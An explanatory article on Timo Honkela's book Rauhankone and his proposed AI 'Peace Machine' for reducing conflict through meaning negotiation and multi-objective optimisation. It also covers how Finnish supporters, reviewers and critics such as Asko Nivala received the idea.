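# How Finland received Timo Honkela's Rauhankone and the Peace Machine idea

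## What did Honkela propose in Rauhankone?

Timo Honkela (1962–2020) was a Finnish researcher in language technology and machine learning, in which computers learn patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. He proposed the Peace Machine, a set of AI tools that would reduce conflict by helping people understand each other. He described the idea in his book *Rauhankone. Tekoälytutkijan testamentti* ("Peace Machine: An AI Researcher's Testament"), which Gaudeamus published in Finnish in 2017.

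Honkela came from Kalajoki, a small town in western Finland. He took a master's degree in computer science at the University of Oulu in 1989 and a doctorate in information technology at Helsinki University of Technology in 1998, according to *Timo Honkela*, a profile he wrote for the University of Helsinki. He worked at a state research centre, ran a company, taught at an art and design school, and in 2014 became a professor at the University of Helsinki and the National Library of Finland. That December, a surgeon removed a tumour from the visual cortex of his brain. He went back to work in autumn 2015.

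The cancer was incurable, and Honkela decided to spend the time he had left on the Peace Machine. Ahlback Agency's *Peace Machine*, a sales page from the firm that handles the book's foreign rights, traces his motives to childhood: his mother took her own life in 1971, and his father, who still carried trauma from the Second World War, raised the eight-year-old alone. The University of Helsinki's *A learning machine as a messenger of peace*, an undated news article from before he wrote the book, reported that he meant to finish the book before he died and that a collection to fund the writing was already under way.

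The research behind the idea began long before Honkela's illness. *GICA*, a project page from Aalto University, where he worked before 2014, lists earlier work that includes his 1993 conference paper on "neural nets that discuss". It also lists a 2006 paper he wrote with Tiina Lindh-Knuutila and Krista Lagus on simulating "meaning negotiation", which became the central part of the Peace Machine.

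### Finding out what people mean

Honkela started from the observation that everyone uses words slightly differently. People rarely notice, because they assume a familiar word means the same thing to others.

The University of Helsinki article describes a computer that would listen to what a person says, read what they write, and slowly learn what they mean by particular words and concepts. Honkela accepted that people would lose some privacy as a result. By comparing what many people mean by their words, the computer could flag the words that they use in different senses.

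A computer cannot directly observe what a person means by a word, so it has to infer the meaning from use, such as which other words the person puts near "fair" and in which situations the person applies it. The Finnish Institute in Japan's notice for Honkela's 2018 seminar in Tokyo, *Professor Timo Honkela presented the Peace Machine Concept in a 2-day seminar*, describes the aim as learning the "individual and context dependent meaning" that a person gives to words. A dictionary with one entry per word would not be enough, so the machine would need something closer to a separate dictionary for each person, with entries that could change with the situation.

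Honkela called this work meaning negotiation (*merkitysneuvottelu*). In *Tieteenalojen erilaiset lähestymistavat* ("The different approaches of the sciences"), an essay for the Finnish journal *Tieteessä tapahtuu*, Honkela (2020) used the term for examining how interpretations differ between individuals. He called it one of the Peace Machine's key areas of development, alongside emotions and society.

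### Two people and the word "fair"

Honkela gave the University of Helsinki's writer the example of fairness. When one person feels that something is fair and another feels that it isn't, he said, they may just be giving "fairness" different meanings, and may not disagree about the thing itself.

To see how a machine could detect this, imagine two sisters who have inherited a farm. The elder stayed and worked on it for twenty years, and the younger moved away. Someone suggests splitting the land equally. The younger sister calls this fair and the elder calls it unfair. Suppose a computer has read years of messages from both, and scores from 0 to 5 how strongly each of them ties the word "fair" to three ideas. (The sisters and the scores are imaginary.)

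| Who is using "fair" | Equal shares | Reward for work | Help for those in need |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elder sister | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Younger sister | 5 | 1 | 2 |

A simple measure of how much the two uses differ is the straight-line distance between the rows. Here it is the square root of (1−5)² + (5−1)² + (2−2)², or about 5.7, and the largest possible distance on this scale is about 8.7. For a word like "hectare", the two rows would be nearly identical and the distance close to zero, so the computer would flag "fair" but not "hectare".

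The sisters could then try to state their views without the flagged word. The younger says an equal split gives each of them the same amount of land. The elder says it ignores twenty years of work. Both statements are true, and each sister can accept the other's, which ends the quarrel if it was only about whether the split should be called "fair".

The sisters' quarrel may not be only a misunderstanding, since they can understand each other perfectly and still disagree about whether equality or work should decide who gets the land. Honkela's wording allows for this, because he said that people in such a dispute *may* not actually disagree. How much the Peace Machine could achieve through language alone depends on how many real conflicts would end once the two sides understood each other, and the example can't show that.

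### GICA, the method Honkela already had

Honkela and five colleagues had published a method for this kind of comparison in 2010, called Grounded Intersubjective Concept Analysis (GICA). According to Aalto University's page, GICA takes its data from a survey or a body of text that shows how different people use particular terms. It arranges the data in a three-way table of people, concepts and contexts, whereas ordinary text analysis would have only terms and documents. Flattening this into a two-way table lets standard statistical methods identify groups of people who understand a concept in a similar way.

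One way to flatten the data is to give each pairing of a person and a concept its own row, with the contexts as columns. The sisters' table has that form, with two people, one concept and three contexts. Honkela's group tried GICA on health-related concepts and on the State of the Union addresses of US presidents. Those trials covered far less than everybody's speech and writing, but the core of the Peace Machine did rest on a method that researchers had run on data.

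The Aalto page also distinguishes two failures that hidden differences in meaning can cause. In a false disagreement, people hold similar views but have learned to express them differently. In a false agreement, their shared wording hides a real difference of opinion. The "fair" example is close to a false disagreement. The sisters would be in false agreement if they both signed a paper promising "a fair division", each with her own sense of the word in mind, and discovered the difference only when the surveyor arrived.

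False agreement seems at least as important for peacemaking, since the University of Helsinki article lists avoiding arguments over the meaning of an agreement as one of the machine's uses. Uncovering a false agreement would immediately create another dispute rather than calm people down, because two people who thought they had settled something would learn that they hadn't. That is still probably worth knowing before anyone signs.

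Honkela's premise that differences in meaning cause much conflict is plausible, but nine years after *Rauhankone*, researchers still don't know how much conflict they cause. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) presents a framework for measuring how people's private understanding of concepts varies, and argues that researchers have neglected the subject. It suggests that such variation could explain how misunderstandings arise and is potentially an underappreciated explanation for disagreement.

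### Emotions and personal assistants

Honkela thought language was only part of the problem. In the University of Helsinki article, he imagined five to seven elements in total and said modelling human emotions was one of the essential ones. Later descriptions group the elements into communication, emotions and society.

The emotional part of the proposal had a practical application. *Merry Christmas, cyborgs* (2017), a Finnish reader's blog post about the book, mentions digital personal assistants that would help people communicate and control their anger. Such an assistant might detect that a message is about to make things worse and suggest waiting or rephrasing it. Neither the blog post nor the university article, which only mentions emotion modelling, explains how this would work. This part of the proposal is much vaguer than the part about word meanings.

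Honkela's later work gives some idea of how an assistant could use what it had learned about a person. In *Co-Operation as an Asymmetric Form of Human-Computer Creativity*, Hämäläinen and Honkela (2019) discussed dialogue systems that have a set message to convey but some freedom in how to word it, and applied their framework to the Peace Machine. They suggested that a system could learn a model of one user's language and adapt its messages to that user's vocabulary. For example, it might describe a flight with tediously long layovers as a "frozen yogurt route" to a traveller who hates frozen yogurt. The model would also help it judge in advance whether the traveller will understand the joke. In a quarrel, an assistant could presumably use such a model to put one person's point into words that the other would understand as intended.

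### Looking for solutions that suit everyone

Honkela also proposed multi-objective optimisation for cases where people understand each other but still want different things. The Peace Machine would use it to look for win-win solutions for several parties.

Multi-objective optimisation keeps a separate score for each party, whereas ordinary optimisation looks for the highest score on a single scale. One option *dominates* another if every party rates it at least as high and at least one party rates it higher. The computer discards every dominated option, leaving those where no party can do better without another doing worse.

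Suppose the sisters rate four plans for the farm from 0 to 10 (again, the numbers are only for illustration):

| Plan | Elder sister | Younger sister |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Split the land equally | 4 | 6 |
| Sell everything and share the money | 2 | 5 |
| Elder keeps the fields, younger gets the forest and the savings | 7 | 7 |
| Elder keeps nearly everything | 9 | 3 |

Both sisters prefer the plan with the fields and the forest to either the equal split or the sale. If they had been arguing only about those two options, the machine would have found them a better one, which is the kind of win-win Honkela had in mind.

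But the plan with the fields and the forest does not dominate the plan in which the elder sister keeps nearly everything, because she rates that plan even higher. To choose between the two, someone has to decide how much one sister's gain counts against the other's loss. The mathematics doesn't include a rule for this, so the sisters still have to decide what is fair.

If the computer misinterprets what the parties say they want, its scores will be wrong and it will optimise for the wrong thing. This part of the machine would therefore depend heavily on the part that deals with meaning.

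### Meetings of a million people

The proposal also covered much more than quarrels between individuals. *Merry Christmas, cyborgs* summarises the book as saying that computer networks could make it possible to consult millions or even hundreds of millions of people directly, and that computers could then analyse the "minutes" of these meetings.

The computers are necessary because of the number of speakers. If a million people each spoke for one minute, one after another, the meeting would last nearly two years without a break. With a hundred million people, it would last about 190 years. So people would have to speak at the same time, in many linked conversations, and no human secretary could read the record. A machine would have to find the common ground and the points of dispute in it.

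A meeting of that size would also include people who speak different languages, so it would need machine translation. According to the blog post, Honkela's basic idea was that existing translation systems were already quite good but dealt only with the "plain information" in what people say, and that computers should go deeper. A translation system can find the Finnish word for "fair", *oikeudenmukainen*, without detecting that a speaker in Oulu and a speaker in Osaka mean different things by their words for it. In a meeting of millions, this problem would come up in every conversation.

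Honkela also connected the social side of the Peace Machine with international norms. In *Tieteenalojen erilaiset lähestymistavat* he wrote of the hope that AI could help to realise the themes of the UN's declaration of human rights broadly across the world. He argued that machine learning cannot simply derive laws and moral principles from human behaviour, and that hand-written rules alone are too crude for the way principles apply to a complicated world, so he thought both had a role.

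### What existed and what was still a vision

Honkela told the University of Helsinki that the technology for most of the machine's elements basically existed. He thought the open questions were how to put the machine into practice and how to sell the idea to people. He allowed about a hundred years for it.

The article does not list the elements he meant, but his other work gives a fair indication. He and his colleagues had used GICA to measure differences in meaning within a group, machine translation was in everyday use, and multi-objective optimisation was an established branch of applied mathematics. By 2020 he could add that the prospects for computer-aided meaning negotiation had improved as more data on language and its contexts became available.

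A machine that learns what every individual means by every word was still a vision, as were the meeting of a million people and a complete Peace Machine with its parts working together. Hämäläinen and Honkela called the Peace Machine a "system concept" in a 2019 paper that they described as theoretical. "The technology basically exists" is best read as referring to the components. Honkela was offering Finnish readers a programme of work. He had spent many years on one part of it and left several others for other people to develop.

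## Who in Finland took up the idea, before and after Honkela's death?

Finns began supporting the Peace Machine before *Rauhankone* was published. Most of those who praised the idea in public knew Honkela, worked with him or helped sell the book, so their comments are better evidence of goodwill than of whether Finns thought the machine would work. A newspaper, a blogger and a historian who also responded were less closely connected to him and the book.

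### Paying for a book that Honkela had not written

The University of Helsinki reported on a collection to fund the writing of *Rauhankone* a week and a half after it began, some time between Honkela's diagnosis in 2014 and the book's publication in 2017. The English version of the article doesn't give the sum raised. It quotes one supporter, identified only as a research professor at the National Consumer Research Centre. He was probably Mika Pantzar, who held that title. Honkela wrote in his university profile that working with Pantzar had greatly added to his understanding of society, economics and communities.

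The research professor was pleasantly surprised by the donations. He hoped that Honkela could start writing soon and believed the book would be "an important contribution". He called Honkela "Socrates-like" because Honkela enjoyed asking strange questions and sharing his thoughts with his followers. The university's writer used the comparison in a heading, "Modern-day Socrates".

This was a supporter's endorsement in a news item from Honkela's own employer. The remark about Socrates is praise for a way of thinking and teaching, and has no bearing on whether a computer could learn what each person means by "fair". The donations are similarly hard to interpret, because some donors may have believed in the machine and others may only have wanted to help a dying man finish his work.

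### An audience of peace mediators

Honkela reportedly presented the idea to professional peacemakers in April 2017, in a keynote speech at the House of the Estates in Helsinki. *Third Conference on National Dialogues*, from the Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland, lists the event there on 5 and 6 April. A national dialogue is a broad negotiation within a country, often meant to end a conflict or manage a political transition.

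The hosts were well placed to use a peace machine if one existed. *Understanding the Impact of Local and Regional Dynamics on National Dialogues*, by the South African conflict-resolution organisation ACCORD, says the ministry arranged the conference with four non-governmental groups. One was the Crisis Management Initiative, a mediation organisation founded by Martti Ahtisaari, a former Finnish president and Nobel peace laureate. Ahtisaari and Hifikepunye Pohamba, a former president of Namibia, spoke at the conference about the peace process that led to Namibia's independence.

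Neither ACCORD's account nor *World's leading peacemakers gathered in Helsinki* (2017), by Finn Church Aid, one of the organisers, mentions Honkela. ACCORD lists twelve sessions, on subjects including land reform, young people's part in national dialogues and the peace process in Myanmar, and none of the titles mentions technology. The session closest to Honkela's interests was probably one on designing peace processes and the "potential for self-mediation", meaning that the parties do some of a mediator's work themselves.

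The two accounts therefore show who heard the speech but not how they received it. An invitation to speak would suggest that at least one organiser thought the idea worth the mediators' time, but not necessarily that the organiser agreed with it. The speech came at a good time. Antti Pentikäinen, who directed a network of religious and traditional peacemakers, told Finn Church Aid that the foreign ministry and Finnish non-governmental organisations were gradually becoming more committed to peace work.

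Pohamba said that peacemakers "need to sit many times and discuss, again and again". A program that spotted differences in meaning early might make a few of those discussions unnecessary, which makes Honkela's interest in peacemaking easy to understand.

### A newspaper, a blogger and a historian

*Helsingin Sanomat*, Finland's largest daily newspaper, called *Rauhankone* "an exceptional non-fiction book", in part because of "its strongly personal nature". Ahlback Agency, which was selling the book, quoted this line in *The Peace Machine*, a sales page from Honkela's lifetime. The agency's translation says "also due to" the personal nature, so the writer had at least one other reason for the praise, which the agency left out. The line praises the book as a piece of writing and doesn't show whether the writer thought the Peace Machine was possible.

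The blog post *Merry Christmas, cyborgs*, from 18 December 2017, is the clearest case of an ordinary reader responding to the book. The blogger was friendly, writing that Honkela "takes on a bold task" and finding the basic idea simple "in principle", which may hint at a doubt about the practice, though the post doesn't develop one. Most of the post's opinions concern Yuval Noah Harari's *Homo Deus* and its account of "dataism", a way of thinking that values data and algorithms for their own sake. The blogger considered Harari's view exaggerated "but not without merit", and gave no such verdict on Honkela.

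The pairing still gives some idea of how a Finnish reader might have come to *Rauhankone* in 2017. The blogger treated it as one of the season's books about algorithms and society, with a narrower subject than Harari's. In a footnote, the blogger explained that they had never met Honkela, but that their grandmother had apparently been his first primary school teacher in Kalajoki.

Scholars outside Honkela's field also noticed the book. Paju (2018) reviewed it in *Kuinka tekoälyllä voi parantaa maailmaa* ("How AI can improve the world"), published in *Agricolan kirja-arvostelut*, an online scholarly journal of book reviews for Finnish historians. The review was independent but not peer-reviewed. Its title repeats the book's promise but doesn't show how far Paju believed it.

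Honkela also had access to a wider academic readership through the journal *Tieteessä tapahtuu*. In 2018 it printed his *Luonnontieteellinen ja humanistinen näkökulma tekoälytutkimukseen* ("A natural-scientific and a humanistic view of AI research"), a reply to the physicist Kari Enqvist. In 2020 it printed his essay *Tieteenalojen erilaiset lähestymistavat*, which mentions the Peace Machine by name. Honkela wrote both columns, so they are evidence that the editors wanted to hear from him but can't count as reviews of his book.

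### Pekka Haavisto's endorsement

The most prominent Finn to recommend *Rauhankone* was Pekka Haavisto, a Green politician. He wrote a short text headed "To the reader" and signed it as a member of parliament and president of the European Institute of Peace, a Brussels organisation that supports mediation. The agency listed the text under "Review links", but it is a promotional endorsement.

Haavisto gave two reasons why Honkela had impressed him when they first met. First, Honkela wanted to use his long experience with AI for mediation, compromises and peaceful solutions. So many war machines were under construction, Haavisto wrote, "and finally someone is creating a peace machine". Second, Honkela's cancer had made him well aware that a person's time is limited, and Haavisto thought it good to leave behind something that would give later generations better options.

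He called the idea "both respectable and fascinating". He suggested that the machine might help the parties to a conflict "find optimal solutions", advise the UN Security Council, or be "an app in our phone" for everyday conflicts, since "peace begins at home". He ended by recommending the book "to everyone who wants new perspectives for peace making".

Haavisto had been the European Union's special representative for Sudan during the war in Darfur, so he knew the work that the machine was supposed to help with. His interest therefore carries more weight than a politician's usual courtesy to an author. But he recommended the book for its "new perspectives" and wrote "might" when describing both of the machine's diplomatic uses. He didn't say that he expected anyone to build it.

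He also left out meaning negotiation, the part of the proposal Honkela had researched most. The phrase "optimal solutions" sounds more like multi-objective optimisation. The Security Council would be a hard test for that approach, because its permanent members often understand each other well and still want different things.

Ahlback Agency used Haavisto's text at least three times. A shorter version appears in *French rights sold to The Peace Machine by Timo Honkela*, its notice about the French edition, and a still shorter one is on the sales page that the agency revised after Honkela died.

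| Where the text appeared | Haavisto's title there | What the agency kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales page from Honkela's lifetime | Member of parliament; president of the European Institute of Peace | The full text |
| Notice about the French edition | Member of parliament; president of the European Institute of Peace | The praise for the idea, the possible uses and the recommendation |
| Sales page after Honkela's death | Minister of Foreign Affairs | The possible uses only |

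Haavisto wrote the text before he became foreign minister in June 2019. Someone who sees only the last version, which leaves out his recommendation of the book, could easily conclude that he backed a machine to advise the Security Council while he was foreign minister. The text is evidence of what one experienced politician thought of Honkela's idea, but it doesn't establish that the Finnish government had a position on it.

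### Selling the idea abroad

The French notice carries two further endorsements, neither of them Finnish. Donald Wunsch, an engineering professor at Missouri University of Science and Technology, called the Peace Machine "the most likely outcome". That is a bolder forecast than Honkela's. Honkela had allowed about a hundred years and, according to Ahlback Agency's summary, thought that people and societies can choose whether to take up the good uses of AI. Wunsch had also written a chapter of *Rauhankone*, *How Can a Machine Promote Peace?* (2017), so he was not an independent judge.

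The other came from France Roque of Éditions Saint-Simon, the French publisher, who called it "a brilliant book". Roque particularly liked the autobiographical side, which she thought brought readers close to a technical subject and opened it to a wide audience. *Helsingin Sanomat* and Haavisto had also singled out the personal side of the project. Honkela's story evidently did a lot to win people over, so their praise is harder to use as a judgement of the machine.

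Koolibri bought the Estonian rights, and the agency had an English manuscript to show to other publishers. The older sales page has a second list of rights, with HarperCollins as the buyer for English. That list has Gummerus as the Finnish publisher, but Gaudeamus published *Rauhankone*, so the list almost certainly belongs to a different book and isn't good evidence that HarperCollins bought this one.

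Finnish institutions also helped present the idea abroad. On 19 and 20 June 2018, the Finnish Institute in Japan held a seminar on it in Tokyo. Honkela discussed the Peace Machine with Shugo Nakamura, a professor at Toyo University, at the Finnish embassy on the first day, and lectured about the book at the university the next day. The embassy, the university and Business Finland, the Finnish state's trade and innovation agency, supported the event, and the institute offered summaries of the book in English and Japanese.

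This is the strongest evidence that Finnish public bodies put some effort into promoting the idea. Cultural institutes and embassies do the same for many authors, and it brought Honkela an audience but no money or staff to build anything. The institute's notice contains no new assessment. It opens with the same question as the University of Helsinki's earlier article, about letting a computer listen to everything we say, and repeats several of that article's sentences almost word for word.

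At home, the agency told publishers in its midsummer newsletter that Honkela was in Japan and called his book a "nonfiction highlight of the spring". The same issue had news of several novels and a book about saunas.

### After May 2020

Honkela died in May 2020, aged 57. His University of Helsinki profile gives the date as 5 May, while other biographical listings give 9 May. *Keskipohjanmaa*, a regional newspaper in western Finland, reported his death on 10 May. Its headline described him as an emeritus professor and AI researcher from Kalajoki.

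His colleagues in language technology at the University of Helsinki posted a short tribute on their research group's news page. They called him "our friend and colleague" and remembered him by sharing two links about the Peace Machine "once again", so the group had publicised the idea before. They wrote that he died "last week", which doesn't settle whether he died on 5 May or 9 May, because both dates fell in the same week.

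The colleagues hoped that his spirit would "inspire us also in the future". They didn't announce a project to continue the Peace Machine, but a few lines of mourning would have been an unlikely place to do so. The same news page reports that the group had released its machine translation models, called OPUS-MT, through a widely used software library from the company Hugging Face, where more than 1,000 of them were available. Honkela's meetings of millions would have needed machine translation, but the group presented the models as general translation tools and didn't connect them with his plan in its announcement.

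## What doubts did Finns raise, and how did Honkela answer?

Most of the recorded doubts about the Peace Machine come from Honkela himself. No Finnish critic is known to have published a full-length case against it, and the closest thing to a scholar's objection is one sentence in a philosophy magazine.

### Leibniz and the wars of religion

The cultural historian Asko Nivala wrote in *Onko tekoälyä olemassa?* ("Does AI exist?"), a 2019 article for the magazine *niin & näin*, that the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716) had promised that machines would end Europe's wars of religion. Turning thought into mathematics would prevent theological misunderstandings. Nivala added that this was a little like *Rauhankone*.

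It is a passing remark in a seven-page history of AI, with a footnote to the book, and not a review. Its placement does make it seem somewhat critical, because Nivala's next section begins by observing that the history of computing and AI is full of grand plans and utopian promises that nobody managed to carry out. He didn't include *Rauhankone* among them, but a reader could easily do so.

Leibniz wanted an alphabet whose signs stood for concepts instead of sounds, so that people could check a statement by arithmetic. Roinila gives an example in *Tekoälyn varhaishistoriaa* ("On the early history of AI"). If the number for "animal" is 2 and the number for "rational" is 3, then the number for "human", a rational animal, is 2 × 3 = 6. Since 6 is divisible by 3, every human is rational. People who disagreed about something harder could sit down together and say "Calculemus!" ("Let us calculate!").

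We can apply Leibniz's method to the two sisters and their farm by assigning 2 to "division", 5 to "equal" and 7 to "according to work". An equal division is then 2 × 5 = 10. The younger sister takes "fair" to mean equal, so her number for "fair" is 5. Since 10 is divisible by 5, she finds the equal split fair. The elder takes "fair" to mean according to work, so her number is 7. Since 10 isn't divisible by 7, she finds the equal split unfair. Both sisters have calculated correctly, but Leibniz's method can't help them until someone fixes a single number for "fair", and they disagree about what it should be. Honkela's machine would begin with the two different numbers and show them to the sisters.

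So Leibniz and Honkela saw a similar problem but proposed nearly opposite solutions. In 1662, two French followers of Descartes, Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole, described the problem in terms even closer to Honkela's. According to Roinila, they thought that confusion often arises because people use the same word for different things, and that the best remedy would be a completely new language in which each word had only one meaning. Honkela wanted to keep the existing language and model how each person uses it.

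Honkela's essay *Tieteenalojen erilaiset lähestymistavat* came out a few months after Nivala's article. It doesn't mention Nivala or Leibniz, but it shows how differently Honkela thought. He wanted to bridge universalist and relativist views of the world. He wrote that taking relativity into account does not mean that anything goes, because meaning negotiation would let researchers study subjectivity exactly. He also complained that scientists often use Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, to cut away real complexity.

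In a letter of 1629, Descartes argued that anyone making a universal language would first have to put all human thoughts in order, down to their simplest parts. Leibniz noted in the margin of his copy that the language could grow along with human knowledge. Honkela didn't need a complete list of human thoughts, but his approach has a smaller version of the same problem. In the sisters' table, somebody had to decide which three ideas to score. If the elder sister cares most about a promise their father made to her, that promise won't be in the table.

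Nivala's comparison fits best on the causes of war. Leibniz and Honkela both treated misunderstanding as a major source of conflict. But the rulers who fought the wars of religion also wanted land and power, and better theology wouldn't have removed those motives. Nivala did not make this argument, but Honkela had a partial answer to it in multi-objective optimisation, which he saw as a way to search for win-win solutions.

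### A hundred years

Nivala's history of disappointments includes the perceptron, the first neural network, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built in 1958. Rosenblatt told *The New York Times* that perceptrons would one day walk, talk, see, be conscious and reproduce. In 1960 the Finnish regional newspaper *Länsi-Savo* ran a story about the "machine that knows the alphabet". In the 1970s researchers largely gave up on neural networks and funders cut their support. Nivala thought it quite possible that AI would stall again for years or decades.

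Honkela had guarded against this kind of disappointment by setting a long timescale. Several years before Nivala's article, and before he had written the book, he told the University of Helsinki, "I expect a time span of one hundred years or so." He was not replying to Nivala, but the estimate separates him from Rosenblatt's contemporaries, who expected human-level AI within a few years.

It also makes his forecast very hard to test, because nobody can check it until the 2110s and the interview contains no earlier milestones. Ahlback Agency was less cautious in its sales copy for the book, which opened by asking whether world peace was "possible – or even inevitable".

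Some of the promises on Nivala's list were fulfilled late. He mentions the failed Cold War attempt to translate Russian into English by machine, but machine translation was an everyday tool by the time he was writing. Machines that run on neural networks now fulfil the first three of Rosenblatt's five predictions. These examples are decent support for a long time horizon, but they don't show whether people will use the technology for peace.

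In 2019, Nivala wrote that neural networks still didn't understand the context of words or pictures. He tested one on Berthe Morisot's painting *The Cradle*. The network, trained on photographs, gave a 69.5% probability to a mosquito net and 21.1% to a cradle, which Nivala found surprisingly good in the circumstances. In 2026, a language model can follow a long argument between two people and explain in plain words what each of them means by "fair", which removes much of the technical doubt about that part of the Peace Machine.

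Researchers have also begun to try AI on problems similar to those Honkela wanted to address. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, and *AI Application Gives Users Real-Time Feedback on the Level of Peace* (2026) presents a tool for people watching videos on social media. Both projects are much narrower than Honkela's proposal.

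Other Finns were writing about much shorter horizons. In 2020, the futures researchers Osmo Kuusi and Sirkka Heinonen wrote in *Tieteessä tapahtuu*, which had printed Honkela's essay two issues earlier, about an international study of work and technology up to 2050. They thought few of the study's expert panellists doubted that AI comparable to humans would be spreading by 2050.

The two forecasts don't really conflict, because Honkela expected the delay to come less from the technology than from putting it to use and persuading people. Kuusi and Heinonen gave examples of such delays. In the early 1980s forecasters expected paper to vanish quickly from offices, but its use fell only after 2000. IBM's medical system Watson spread more slowly than the company had predicted, partly because doctors distrusted it. A machine meant to mediate between enemies would presumably meet much more distrust.

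### Letting a computer listen

The University of Helsinki's writer admitted that a computer listening to everything we say "may sound frightening". Honkela readily agreed that the loss of privacy was a disadvantage. But he said people already let social media analyse them, so "the right incentives could solve this issue".

This is a reasonable prediction about behaviour, since people do hand over a great deal of personal data in return for something useful or entertaining. It is weaker as a defence of the machine, because people's acceptance of one kind of surveillance doesn't show that they are right to accept it, or that they should accept another.

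The risks are also different in a conflict. A social media company that misjudges someone's tastes shows them the wrong advertisement, but a Peace Machine would hold a detailed model of what each side means, fears and might settle for. An opponent who obtained that model would have a large advantage in the negotiation, so the people who most need help with a conflict have the strongest reasons to refuse to be recorded. Honkela's answer about incentives doesn't address this problem, and nobody in the Finnish sources seems to have raised it with him.

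How much privacy people would lose depends on which version of the machine is built. Only the full vision needs a computer that listens to every conversation. GICA, the method Honkela's group had already tried, can work from a survey, so two negotiating teams could answer questions about a few disputed words and keep everything else private.

The law could also be an obstacle. In *Tieteessä tapahtuu*, Kuusi and Heinonen imagined a future "Big Brother EU" that might forbid the use of personal data, even with the person's consent, if there were the slightest sign that someone could misuse it. They worried that such rules would prevent the development of a personal AI that learns alongside its owner. They weren't writing about the Peace Machine, but such rules would have affected Honkela's digital assistants too.

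### The quarrel with Kari Enqvist

Honkela's one public dispute about AI with another Finnish scientist was not about the Peace Machine. In 2018 the physicist Kari Enqvist wrote a column on AI for the website of Yle, Finland's public broadcaster. Honkela replied with *Luonnontieteellinen ja humanistinen näkökulma tekoälytutkimukseen*, in which he called the column "narrow" and said it lacked vision. He was writing about AI's future role in society, and stated that he wasn't referring here to the idea that AI could promote peace and sustainable development.

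Honkela chose which of Enqvist's lines to quote, and probably picked the ones he liked least. Enqvist had ended by writing that a great wind was rising, that the human world was changing perhaps more than at any time since industrialisation, and that he wished we knew how to prepare. Honkela thought the "perhaps" played the change down. He also thought we could ask sociologists, historians, anthropologists, linguists and others how to prepare. He considered physics, with its formulas relating a few variables, only a modest start for understanding human communities.

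Honkela grouped Enqvist with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, whom Enqvist had mentioned. Enqvist was probably referring to *How the Enlightenment Ends* (Kissinger, 2018), an essay in *The Atlantic* in which Kissinger warned that people had failed to reckon with the consequences of a new technological revolution. Honkela thought such writers expressed worry but went no further. He did not believe machines were about to seize power, and thought the important questions were what the people who control them would do and how wisely society could regulate the development.

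One argument in the reply is relevant to the Peace Machine, though Honkela didn't apply it there. To the common complaint that machine learning rarely has enough data, he answered that no human has unlimited data either, and that a machine can learn to drive lorries or diagnose illnesses from the data of a million or a billion people. That works when everyone's data is useful for the same task. But a machine that learns what *one* person means by "fair" can learn it only from that person's words, and few people use the word every day. Current language models ease the problem because they first learn the language from an enormous number of writers and can then adapt to one person from a few examples.

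Honkela ended by asking Enqvist's forgiveness for any hurt he had caused. He wrote that issues may compete but people shouldn't, and that even a clever barb is a barb. By Honkela's own distinction, part of the quarrel looks like a false disagreement, since both men thought that a very large change was coming and that society wasn't ready for it.

Enqvist's unease was probably not typical of what Finns read about AI. Slotte Dufva and Mertala (2021), in *Sähköä ja alkemiaa* ("Electricity and alchemy"), studied 45 articles that Yle published on its website between February and July 2020. Men who worked in business and industry spoke most often, and the futures in the articles mostly continued the present economic order. Slotte Dufva and Mertala also cite a 2018 thesis by Joanna Jokela, who found that talk justifying AI dominated the Finnish media debate. In a 2017 interim report from the Ministry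 of Economic Affairs and Employment, for example, AI was "the new electricity" and was expected to bring growth and productivity. A machine for peace didn't fit well into that debate, which may partly explain why so few people argued with Honkela about it.

### What a machine can't learn by watching people

Honkela made his most serious concession in *Tieteenalojen erilaiset lähestymistavat*, an essay about why the humanities and social sciences can't simply copy the methods of physics. Without being forced to by any critic, he conceded that a machine can't learn laws and moral principles simply by watching people. He argued that people make choices that simple formulas don't capture, so models that predict human affairs are hard and sometimes practically impossible to build.

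Suppose that in the imaginary sisters' district, fathers have nearly always left the farm to a son. A computer trained on two centuries of wills would learn that pattern very accurately. If it then advised families to follow the pattern, it would be treating an old custom as justice. More data wouldn't help, because most of the extra wills would show the same pattern.

Honkela wanted to combine learning with rules, and he hoped that AI could advance the themes of the UN's declaration of human rights. The declaration gives the machine a standard from outside the data. With it, the machine could show the family that custom favours a son and that this custom discriminates against daughters.

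But people can also disagree about what the declaration's words mean. Article 23 gives everyone who works the right to "just and favourable remuneration", and the elder sister, after twenty years on the farm, could cite it to argue against the equal split. Her sister could reply that "just" means something else. Honkela had seen this difficulty, and in the same essay he used justice as his example of a word that people understand differently. A machine could show the sisters their two readings of Article 23, but they or a court would still have to choose one.
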